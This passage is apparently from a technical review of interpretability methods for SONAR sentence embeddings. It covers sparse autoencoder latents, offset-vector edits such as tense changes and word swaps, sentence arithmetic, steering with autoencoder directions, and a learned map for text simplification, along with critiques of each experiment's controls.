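They prove that compact capture will occur under certain conditions. For a structure that spans k dimensions, k latents must span exactly the same subspace, the reconstruction error must be small, and every pair of directions in the dictionary must have an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 0.33 for a circle (k = 2) and 0.09 for the character-count curve (k = 6). Even 131,072 random directions would include pairs with a cosine of about 0.2, so the guarantee would not cover that curve. The proof also assumes an ideal encoder, which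 a trained one only approximates. Compact capture may still happen when the conditions fail, but a dictionary as large as SONAR's has plenty of latents that could each represent a separate part of a curve.

To recover the whole structure, Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they are active. They record each latent as on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = 0) and fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics:

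P(s) ∝ exp( Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ )

The number hᵢ reflects how often latent i is active. After accounting for the other latents, Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Latents that cover different parts of one curve often show this negative relationship, so strong negative values are informative too. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes. Comparing only the latents' directions can miss these groups. The researchers warn that the method is unreliable when latents respond to several unrelated things, though they consider it the best option for now. The SONAR dictionary has 8.6 billion pairs of latents, so anyone applying the method would have to start with a small selection.

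Curves may also explain why two training runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. A circle has no natural starting point, so one run may centre a latent on noon and another on 12:20. Pochinkov and Darmawan have published two additional large training runs, so each latent in one dictionary could be compared with the most similar direction in another. By chance, the best match among 131,072 directions would have a cosine of about 0.14. Latents with a match near 1 are the safest to interpret individually. Groups of latents that span the same subspace in both dictionaries but don't match one by one may belong to a curve.

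A more direct test would vary one quantity in otherwise identical sentences, such as the temperature in a weather report, and plot each latent's activation against it. A few broad, overlapping responses would suggest compact capture, while a row of narrow peaks would suggest shattering. Text length would be a good first quantity to test, because it is known for every sentence and *SPARTA* found a SONAR coordinate that varies almost linearly with it. If the dictionary still divides length among many latents, the top ten sentences for each latent would have similar lengths but little else in common, and a labelling model that looks for shared meaning would probably miss the pattern.

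## Changing an embedding and reading the decoded text

Probes and sparse autoencoders find directions that correlate with a property of a text. To test whether SONAR's decoder responds to such a direction, a researcher has to move an embedding along it, decode the result and check whether the property changed. The test needs care because an edit can also change other properties, and the decoder tends to write fluent text from any vector.

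### The procedure

Suppose the question is whether SONAR has a direction for the past tense.

1. Write n pairs of sentences that differ only in tense, such as "She walks home" and "She walked home", and embed them.
2. Average the differences to get the offset vector, v = (1/n) Σ [z(pastᵢ) − z(presentᵢ)].
3. Take the embedding z of a new present-tense sentence and add the offset, scaled by a factor k: z′ = z + k v.
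4. Decode z′. Decode z as well, to see what the round trip changes without any edit.
5. Encode both outputs again. Call the results z₁ (edited) and z₀ (unedited).
6. Score the intended change (is the sentence now in the past tense?) and the unintended ones (did anything else change?).

The re-encoded vectors provide a score that doesn't depend on reading the text:

s = (z₁ − z₀) · v / (k‖v‖²)

If s is near 1, the text moved about as far along v as the edit did. If s is near 0, the edit had little or no effect on the text in that direction. Subtracting s k v from z₁ − z₀ leaves the movement in all other directions. The length of this remainder measures the side effects.

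Researchers have made such edits on older autoencoders. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) computed a tense vector for restaurant reviews as the difference between the mean embeddings of 100 past-tense and 100 present-tense sentences. The sentences weren't paired, so their differences in topic didn't fully cancel, which would leave an error in the vector of about 10% of the typical distance between two sentence embeddings.

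The paper then added or subtracted the vector to reverse the tense of test sentences. A parser checked the tense, BLEU measured overlap with the input, and a language model's perplexity measured fluency (lower is better).

| Autoencoder | Tense changed (%) | BLEU with input | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial (AAE) | 9.7 | 82.2 | 37.4 |
| Adversarially regularised (ARAE) | 17.2 | 55.7 | 59.1 |
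| AAE with noise on the embedding | 43.6 | 37.5 | 55.8 |
| Variational (β-VAE) | 49.0 | 43.5 | 44.4 |
| AAE with words deleted from the input | 50.3 | 54.3 | 32.0 |

The plain adversarial model has the highest BLEU because its output mostly stayed close to the input, including in tense. Scoring only unintended changes would therefore rank the least effective edit first. BLEU against the input also penalises the intended change, so it is better to compare the output with the correctly edited sentence, where one exists. Even the best models were unreliable. When human judges compared the last two on 200 items, they rated both outputs bad on 67 and both good on 26.

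### Scale and controls

The right value of k is unknown in advance, so testing one value isn't enough. *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2022) uses k to control how strongly an edit changes a sentence's style. Kersting and colleagues moved the SONAR embedding of a sentence about terrible food and slow service towards that of a favourable review. A quarter of the way there, neither complaint had changed. Halfway, the food was excellent but the service was still slow, and at three quarters both were good. A researcher who tried only k = 0.25 would have concluded that the offset had no effect. SONAR also changed "at this restaurant" to "in this restaurant" before any shift, so the comparison should include the text decoded from the unedited embedding.

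Decoded text can hide an edit's partial effect because it shows only the words the decoder selected. *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (2017) sampled 100 sentences from the decoder for each edited vector, which shows how often an edit works. With SONAR, one can also compute the decoder's probability of producing the desired sentence before and after the edit. A rise from one in a million to one in a hundred shows that the edit had an effect, even if the decoded text stays the same.

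The usual control is a random vector with the same norm as k v, which tests whether any change of that size would have had the same effect. This is a weak control, because a random vector has only a small component along the directions that affect the decoded text.

Offsets for unrelated concepts are a stricter control. If adding a "singular to plural" offset of equal length also puts sentences into the past tense, the effect isn't specific to the tense offset. Another option is to reverse the sign of a random half of the pair differences, average all of them, and rescale the result to the length of v. The tense component then mostly cancels, but the vector still comes from differences between real sentences.

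### Swapping one word for another

The ARENA author used offsets to try to change "dog a bit dog b" into "dog a bit cat b". The first offset came from strings of filler tokens:

v₁ = z("_ _ _ cat _") − z("_ _ _ dog _")

Adding it gave "cat a bit cat b". The author reports that in further experiments every "dog" became "cat", regardless of the input, and calls this a general dog-to-cat direction. The second offset came from strings with an extra "dog" at the front:

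v₂ = z("dog _ _ cat _") − z("dog _ _ dog _")

This edit changed only the fourth word, for example turning "dog is happy dog now" into "dog is happy cat now". The author concludes that v₂ captures a word's position as well as its identity.

The two results together reveal something about the encoder. Suppose that each of its output vectors depended only on the token and its slot, g(token, slot), as in the earlier sketch of the position experiment. Averaging over five tokens would give

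5v₁ = g(cat, 4) − g(dog, 4)

and exactly the same for 5v₂, because the extra "dog" cancels. Identical vectors can't have different effects, so the encoder must combine information across tokens. In the string with two dogs, changing the second one probably also changes the output vectors for the first "dog" and for the fillers.

v₁ changed both mentions of "dog", as if the direction encoded which animal the text is about. SONAR's embedding doesn't seem to be a simple count of words either, because v₁ would then have replaced only one "dog" with "cat", leaving one of each.

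The position result has other possible explanations. In v₂, "dog" is present both before and after the change, so the vector may represent "there is now a cat as well as a dog". The decoder then has to put the cat somewhere, and the fourth slot is one of only two candidates. A mirror-image offset would test this:

v₃ = z("cat _ _ dog _") − z("dog _ _ dog _")

If v₂ encodes position, adding v₃ to "dog is happy dog now" should give "cat is happy dog now". If the output is again "dog is happy cat now", the offset encodes only that a cat is present.

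Another possible explanation is that v₁ is longer than v₂. In "_ _ _ dog _", "dog" is the only real word, so the animal's identity may take up more of the embedding. If so, adding half of v₁ might change just one dog. The write-up doesn't give the lengths of the vectors or the number of sentences tested, so we can't tell whether this explanation is right.

### When the decoder overrides an edit

The author next tried to replace the verb with "apple" to get "dog a apple dog b", but the decoder wrote "dog a likes dog b". The author attributes this to the decoder's tendency to generate valid text, which leads it to avoid a noun where a verb should be.

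The preceding words may plausibly outweigh the edit, because the decoder chooses each word using both the embedding and the words it has already written. In a rough model, the odds from these two sources multiply. If the preceding words "dog a" alone make "likes" 1,000 times as probable as "apple", an edit that favours "apple" by a factor of 100 still leaves "likes" 10 times as probable. If the logarithm of the edit's factor grows in proportion to k, the size of the edit, then doubling k raises the factor to 10,000 and makes "apple" 10 times as probable as "likes". Repeating the experiment at k = 2 and k = 3 would therefore show whether the preceding words had merely outweighed the edit.

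The offset itself may also have been at fault. The author computed it from "_ _ apple _ _" and "_ _ bit _ _", but "bit" can be a noun or a verb, and the fillers around it don't indicate which is meant. Subtracting the noun wouldn't cleanly remove the verb. The write-up also describes the subtraction in the wrong order, as "bit" minus "apple", which would push the sentence away from "apple". This is probably a slip in the description, but if the author ran the experiment that way, the result is no evidence about how the decoder treats invalid text.

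Encoding "dog a apple dog b" directly and decoding the result would show whether SONAR can produce the sentence at all. If it can't, no edit could have succeeded. If it can, the next step is to compare the edited vector z′ with the embeddings of "dog a apple dog b" and "dog a likes dog b". If z′ is closer to the first, the edit was good and the error came from the decoder. If z′ is closer to the second, the decoded text matches the vector and the edit missed its target.

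Decoding the same edited vector with a second decoder would also help, since a correction made by the decoder may differ between decoders. SONAR has both its original decoder and the English one that Barrault and colleagues retrained on noisy embeddings. OmniSONAR may offer a similar comparison. Janeiro and colleagues froze its final encoder and continued training the decoder from an earlier version of the model, using only the translation loss. Neither stage of the decoder's training included edited vectors, so OmniSONAR's decoder may correct them as SONAR's does.

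### Arithmetic with whole sentences

Analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen made vector arithmetic famous for single words. *Optimus* (2020), a variational autoencoder, applied it to sentences by decoding z_B − z_A + z_C, where each z is the embedding of a sentence. The paper reports that the change from sentence A to sentence B carried over consistently to sentence C. It gives example outputs but no success rate, and says the model has trouble with long or complex sentences.

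Informal attempts to change a text by editing its SONAR embedding have mostly failed. In the comments under *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, a reader tried four definitions: "A king is a male monarch", "A queen is a female monarch", "A bachelor is an unmarried man" and "A bachelorette is an unmarried woman". SONAR reproduced all four exactly when their embeddings were unedited.

| Calculation | Target | Decoded text |
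| --- | --- | --- |
| king + bachelorette − bachelor | queen | "A kingwoman is a male monarch." |
| king + bachelorette − queen | bachelor | "A bachelor's is a unmarried man." |
| bachelor + queen − king | bachelorette | "A bachelorette is an unmarried woman." |
| bachelor + queen − bachelorette | king | "A queen is a male monarch." |

Only the third is right, though the second is close. Pochinkov, the review's author, agreed that such arithmetic sometimes works but usually fails.

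The four calculations are less independent than they look. Let

e = z(king) + z(bachelorette) − z(bachelor) − z(queen)

The first two results miss their targets by e and the last two by −e, so all four vectors are equally far from their targets. Yet one decodes perfectly and another decodes as "kingwoman". Whether an edit succeeds therefore depends on the error's direction and which sentence the edited vector lands near, as well as on the error's size.

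"Kingwoman" also suggests that the offset may have carried both the concept of being female and the word "woman". The bachelor and bachelorette sentences differ in the words "man" and "woman", which don't occur in the king sentence, and a single pair can't separate the concept from the word. Averaging over pairs that express gender in different words would reduce this problem.

### Nuisance directions that blur an offset

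Averaging removes differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but a few pairs may not be enough if these differences are large. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, had this problem with the language model Gemma 2 2B. They were looking for parallelograms, sets of four concepts in which b − a ≈ d − c, such as Austria to Vienna and Switzerland to Bern. They computed the differences between all pairs of vectors and clustered them. If one direction turned countries into capitals, the country-to-capital differences should form a cluster.

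They first searched the directions of a sparse autoencoder and found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's own activations for word pairs with known relations. In the earliest layer, the leading principal component of the differences between paired words' activations mainly encoded how much the words' last tokens differed in length. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words, so its difference vector pointed in a different direction.

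A made-up example in two dimensions shows the size of the effect. Let the first coordinate record "capital of" and the second change by 0.3 per letter. Vienna has one letter fewer than Austria, and Bern has seven fewer than Switzerland, so the offsets are

(1, −0.3) and (1, −2.1)

Their cosine is 0.67, an angle of about 48°, although the "capital of" part is identical. Without the second coordinate the cosine is 1.

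Li and colleagues removed such directions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA looks for directions w that maximise

(variance between relations along w) / (variance within a relation along w)

Word length varies a lot among country–capital pairs, which makes the denominator large, so LDA gives word length little weight. After this projection, the clusters became much tighter and the parallelograms much more accurate. But LDA uses the labels, and with enough dimensions it can separate labelled groups by chance. Li and colleagues report no test on word pairs left out of the fit. They also showed the improvement on activations, not on the sparse autoencoder directions where the search had failed.

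The same problem probably affects SONAR, whose embeddings strongly encode text length. If û is a unit vector along the length direction, a cleaned offset is

v_clean = v − (v · û) û

The length correction should apply only to the offset. Removing length from the embedding being edited would give the decoder a vector unlike any it was trained on. Some edits also need the length component. Changing "may be available" to "may not be available" adds a word, and without the length component in the offset, the decoder might drop another word to keep the length the same. Decoding with both the original offset v and the corrected offset v_clean would show which has fewer side effects.

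### Steering with sparse autoencoder directions

Linus Lee tried another way to limit side effects in Prism, a project at the software company Notion that he worked on mostly between December 2023 and February 2024. He trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of about 31 million English sentences, produced by Contra, his own family of autoencoders based on Google's T5. GPT-4 labelled the sparse autoencoders' latents. Lee then used three methods to edit embeddings with latents such as "Nautical terms and situations", and decoded the results.

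| Method | What happens to the embedding | Second sentence of the decoded text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the original text) | | "I prototype software interfaces that help us become clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers." |
| Addition | Add the latent's direction | "This research enabled sailors and engineers to make more fragile and colorful vessels" … |
| Sparse autoencoder intervention | Set the latent's activation, then rebuild the embedding | "She designed software and creative ideas to help crews become more proficient" … |
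| Feature gradients | Start from addition, then adjust until the activations match a target | "She trains her crew to become better thinkers and more prolific swimmers." |

Lee thought the last method kept the most of the original wording while still expressing the nautical theme. He found addition best for broad changes of topic or style, and feature gradients best for precise ones, such as adding a particular word or number. He based this on hundreds of edits but did no rigorous comparison.

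The first two methods are more alike than they seem. To rebuild the embedding, Lee decodes the altered activations and adds back whatever the sparse autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Since that decoder is linear, changing latent j from fⱼ to t gives

z′ = z + (t − fⱼ) dⱼ

This also adds a multiple of the direction dⱼ to the embedding. If Lee's code follows his description, the two methods can differ only in the size of that multiple, and the cleaner output may simply come from a smaller one.

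The comparison with feature gradients has a similar problem. Lee describes adjusting the embedding until its activations match the desired ones, including the nautical latent. In his published code, however, the target appears to be the original activations, without the nautical change. With that target, the adjustment would pull the embedding back towards the unedited text, which would also preserve the wording. A fair comparison would require tuning each method to produce the same amount of nautical language, then counting the other changes.

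Lee chose the examples by hand and didn't include an unedited round trip. This check matters more for Contra than for SONAR, because a model from Contra's family badly garbled an ordinary paragraph in the forum review. The speaker changes from "I" to "she" in two of the nautical edits and in an edit for randomness, so this side effect seems unrelated to the nautical direction.

Lee's "Written in French language" latent turned the English passage into broken French, but shifting SONAR embeddings from English to Spanish left the decoded text unchanged. This may be because SONAR's decoder, unlike the one Lee used, receives a separate token that sets the output language.

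### Learning a map from complex to simple sentences

Adding a fixed offset makes the same change to every embedding, but some changes need to depend on the sentence. For example, simplifying a legal clause takes different edits from simplifying a chemical description. Shardlow (2025), in *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings*, therefore trained a small neural network to predict a simplified sentence's SONAR embedding from the original's, without changing the SONAR encoder or decoder.

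Shardlow first checked that encoding and then decoding a sentence preserves its reading difficulty. On 2,000 complex sentences from ASSET, a collection of crowdsourced simplifications, the average Flesch–Kincaid grade (the US school year a text suits) went from 11.25 to 11.18, and for the simple versions it went from 8.46 to 8.55. The decoder therefore doesn't simplify or complicate sentences much by itself.

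The networks were trained on 486,332 sentence pairs automatically matched between English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, and 2,000 pairs from ASSET. Each network had one hidden layer of 256 to 4,096 units. The network Shardlow tested had 2,048 hidden units and about 4.2 million parameters. The table gives its results on held-out ASSET sentences, alongside those of a translation-style simplification model and GPT-3.5.

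| Measure | SONAR map | Simplification model | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading grade (originals 11.7, references 8.2) | 8.3 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| BLEURT (similarity in meaning to references) | 0.591 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| SARI (overall quality of word changes) | 38.1 | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| SARI, words correctly kept | 40.8 | 58.1 | 58.1 |

The map matched the reading grade of the human simplifications almost exactly but was much worse at keeping the right words. In the offset test's terms, both the intended and unintended changes were large.

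The reading grade is also easy to lower without simplifying the language. It rises by 0.39 for each extra word per sentence, so cutting about nine words from every sentence would account for the whole drop from 11.7 to 8.3. Length is prominent in SONAR embeddings, so the network could have learned mostly to shorten sentences. Shardlow doesn't report the obvious baseline of adding the average difference between simple and complex embeddings. Without it, we can't tell whether the network's changes depend on the sentence or are close to one fixed offset.

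The training loss suggests that the predictions were imprecise. The tested network's final mean squared error was 3.65 × 10⁻⁵. If this is an average over the 1,024 coordinates, as is standard, the typical distance from the target embedding was √(1,024 × 3.65 × 10⁻⁵), or 0.19, about four fifths of the estimated length of a SONAR vector. Some of that error may come from poorly matched training pairs. Training with squared error also pushes a network to predict an average of the possible simplifications, a problem that also hurt the first version of the Large Concept Model.

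Shardlow applied the same English-trained network to German and Spanish. SARI was 37.2 for German, close to the English score, but only 26.0 for Spanish. Shardlow suggests that German may do better because it is closer to English, but notes that there isn't enough data to tell. Subject matter could also explain the gap, since the German sentences came from the web and the Spanish ones from announcements of clinical trials. Even the German outputs included serious errors. For example, a sentence about Google putting 17 museums online more than a year earlier became one about over a thousand museums, 17 years ago.

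### What successes and failures license

A successful edit is evidence that the decoder responds to a direction, but it doesn't show that the encoder uses that particular direction. Suppose that v turns "dog" into "cat", and that the decoder tolerates random noise w of the same length as v. Then v + w also works as a dog-to-cat vector, though its cosine with v is only about 0.71. Two such vectors with independent noise would have a cosine of about 0.5, so two researchers could report "cat directions" 60° apart that both produce working edits.

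To find out how the encoder uses a direction such as v, one has to measure embeddings of ordinary text. One can embed natural sentences about cats and about dogs, including some with "kitten" or "puppy", and check whether the two groups differ along v. If they also differ along many other directions, v is only part of how the embedding stores the animal. To test this, one can remove the component along v from the embeddings of the cat sentences and decode the results. If the decoder still writes "cat", the information is available elsewhere in the vector.

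The effect of v on unrelated sentences also matters. If the dog-to-cat offset only swaps one animal for another, adding it to "The train was late" should change nothing. If the decoded text mentions a cat, the vector adds cats, and the clean swap depended on the original sentence containing a dog to replace.

Failed edits are harder to interpret, because the shift may have been too small, the offset may not suit the new context, or the decoder may have corrected the result. The one-slot shift vector failed when the filler token changed. The same vector had already worked at that scale, so the change in context probably caused the failure. The English-to-Spanish shift may have been too small. To count a failure as evidence that SONAR doesn't encode a concept along v, a researcher would need to show that larger values of k also fail, that v works on sentences like those it came from, and that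 SONAR can reproduce the target sentence after encoding it directly.
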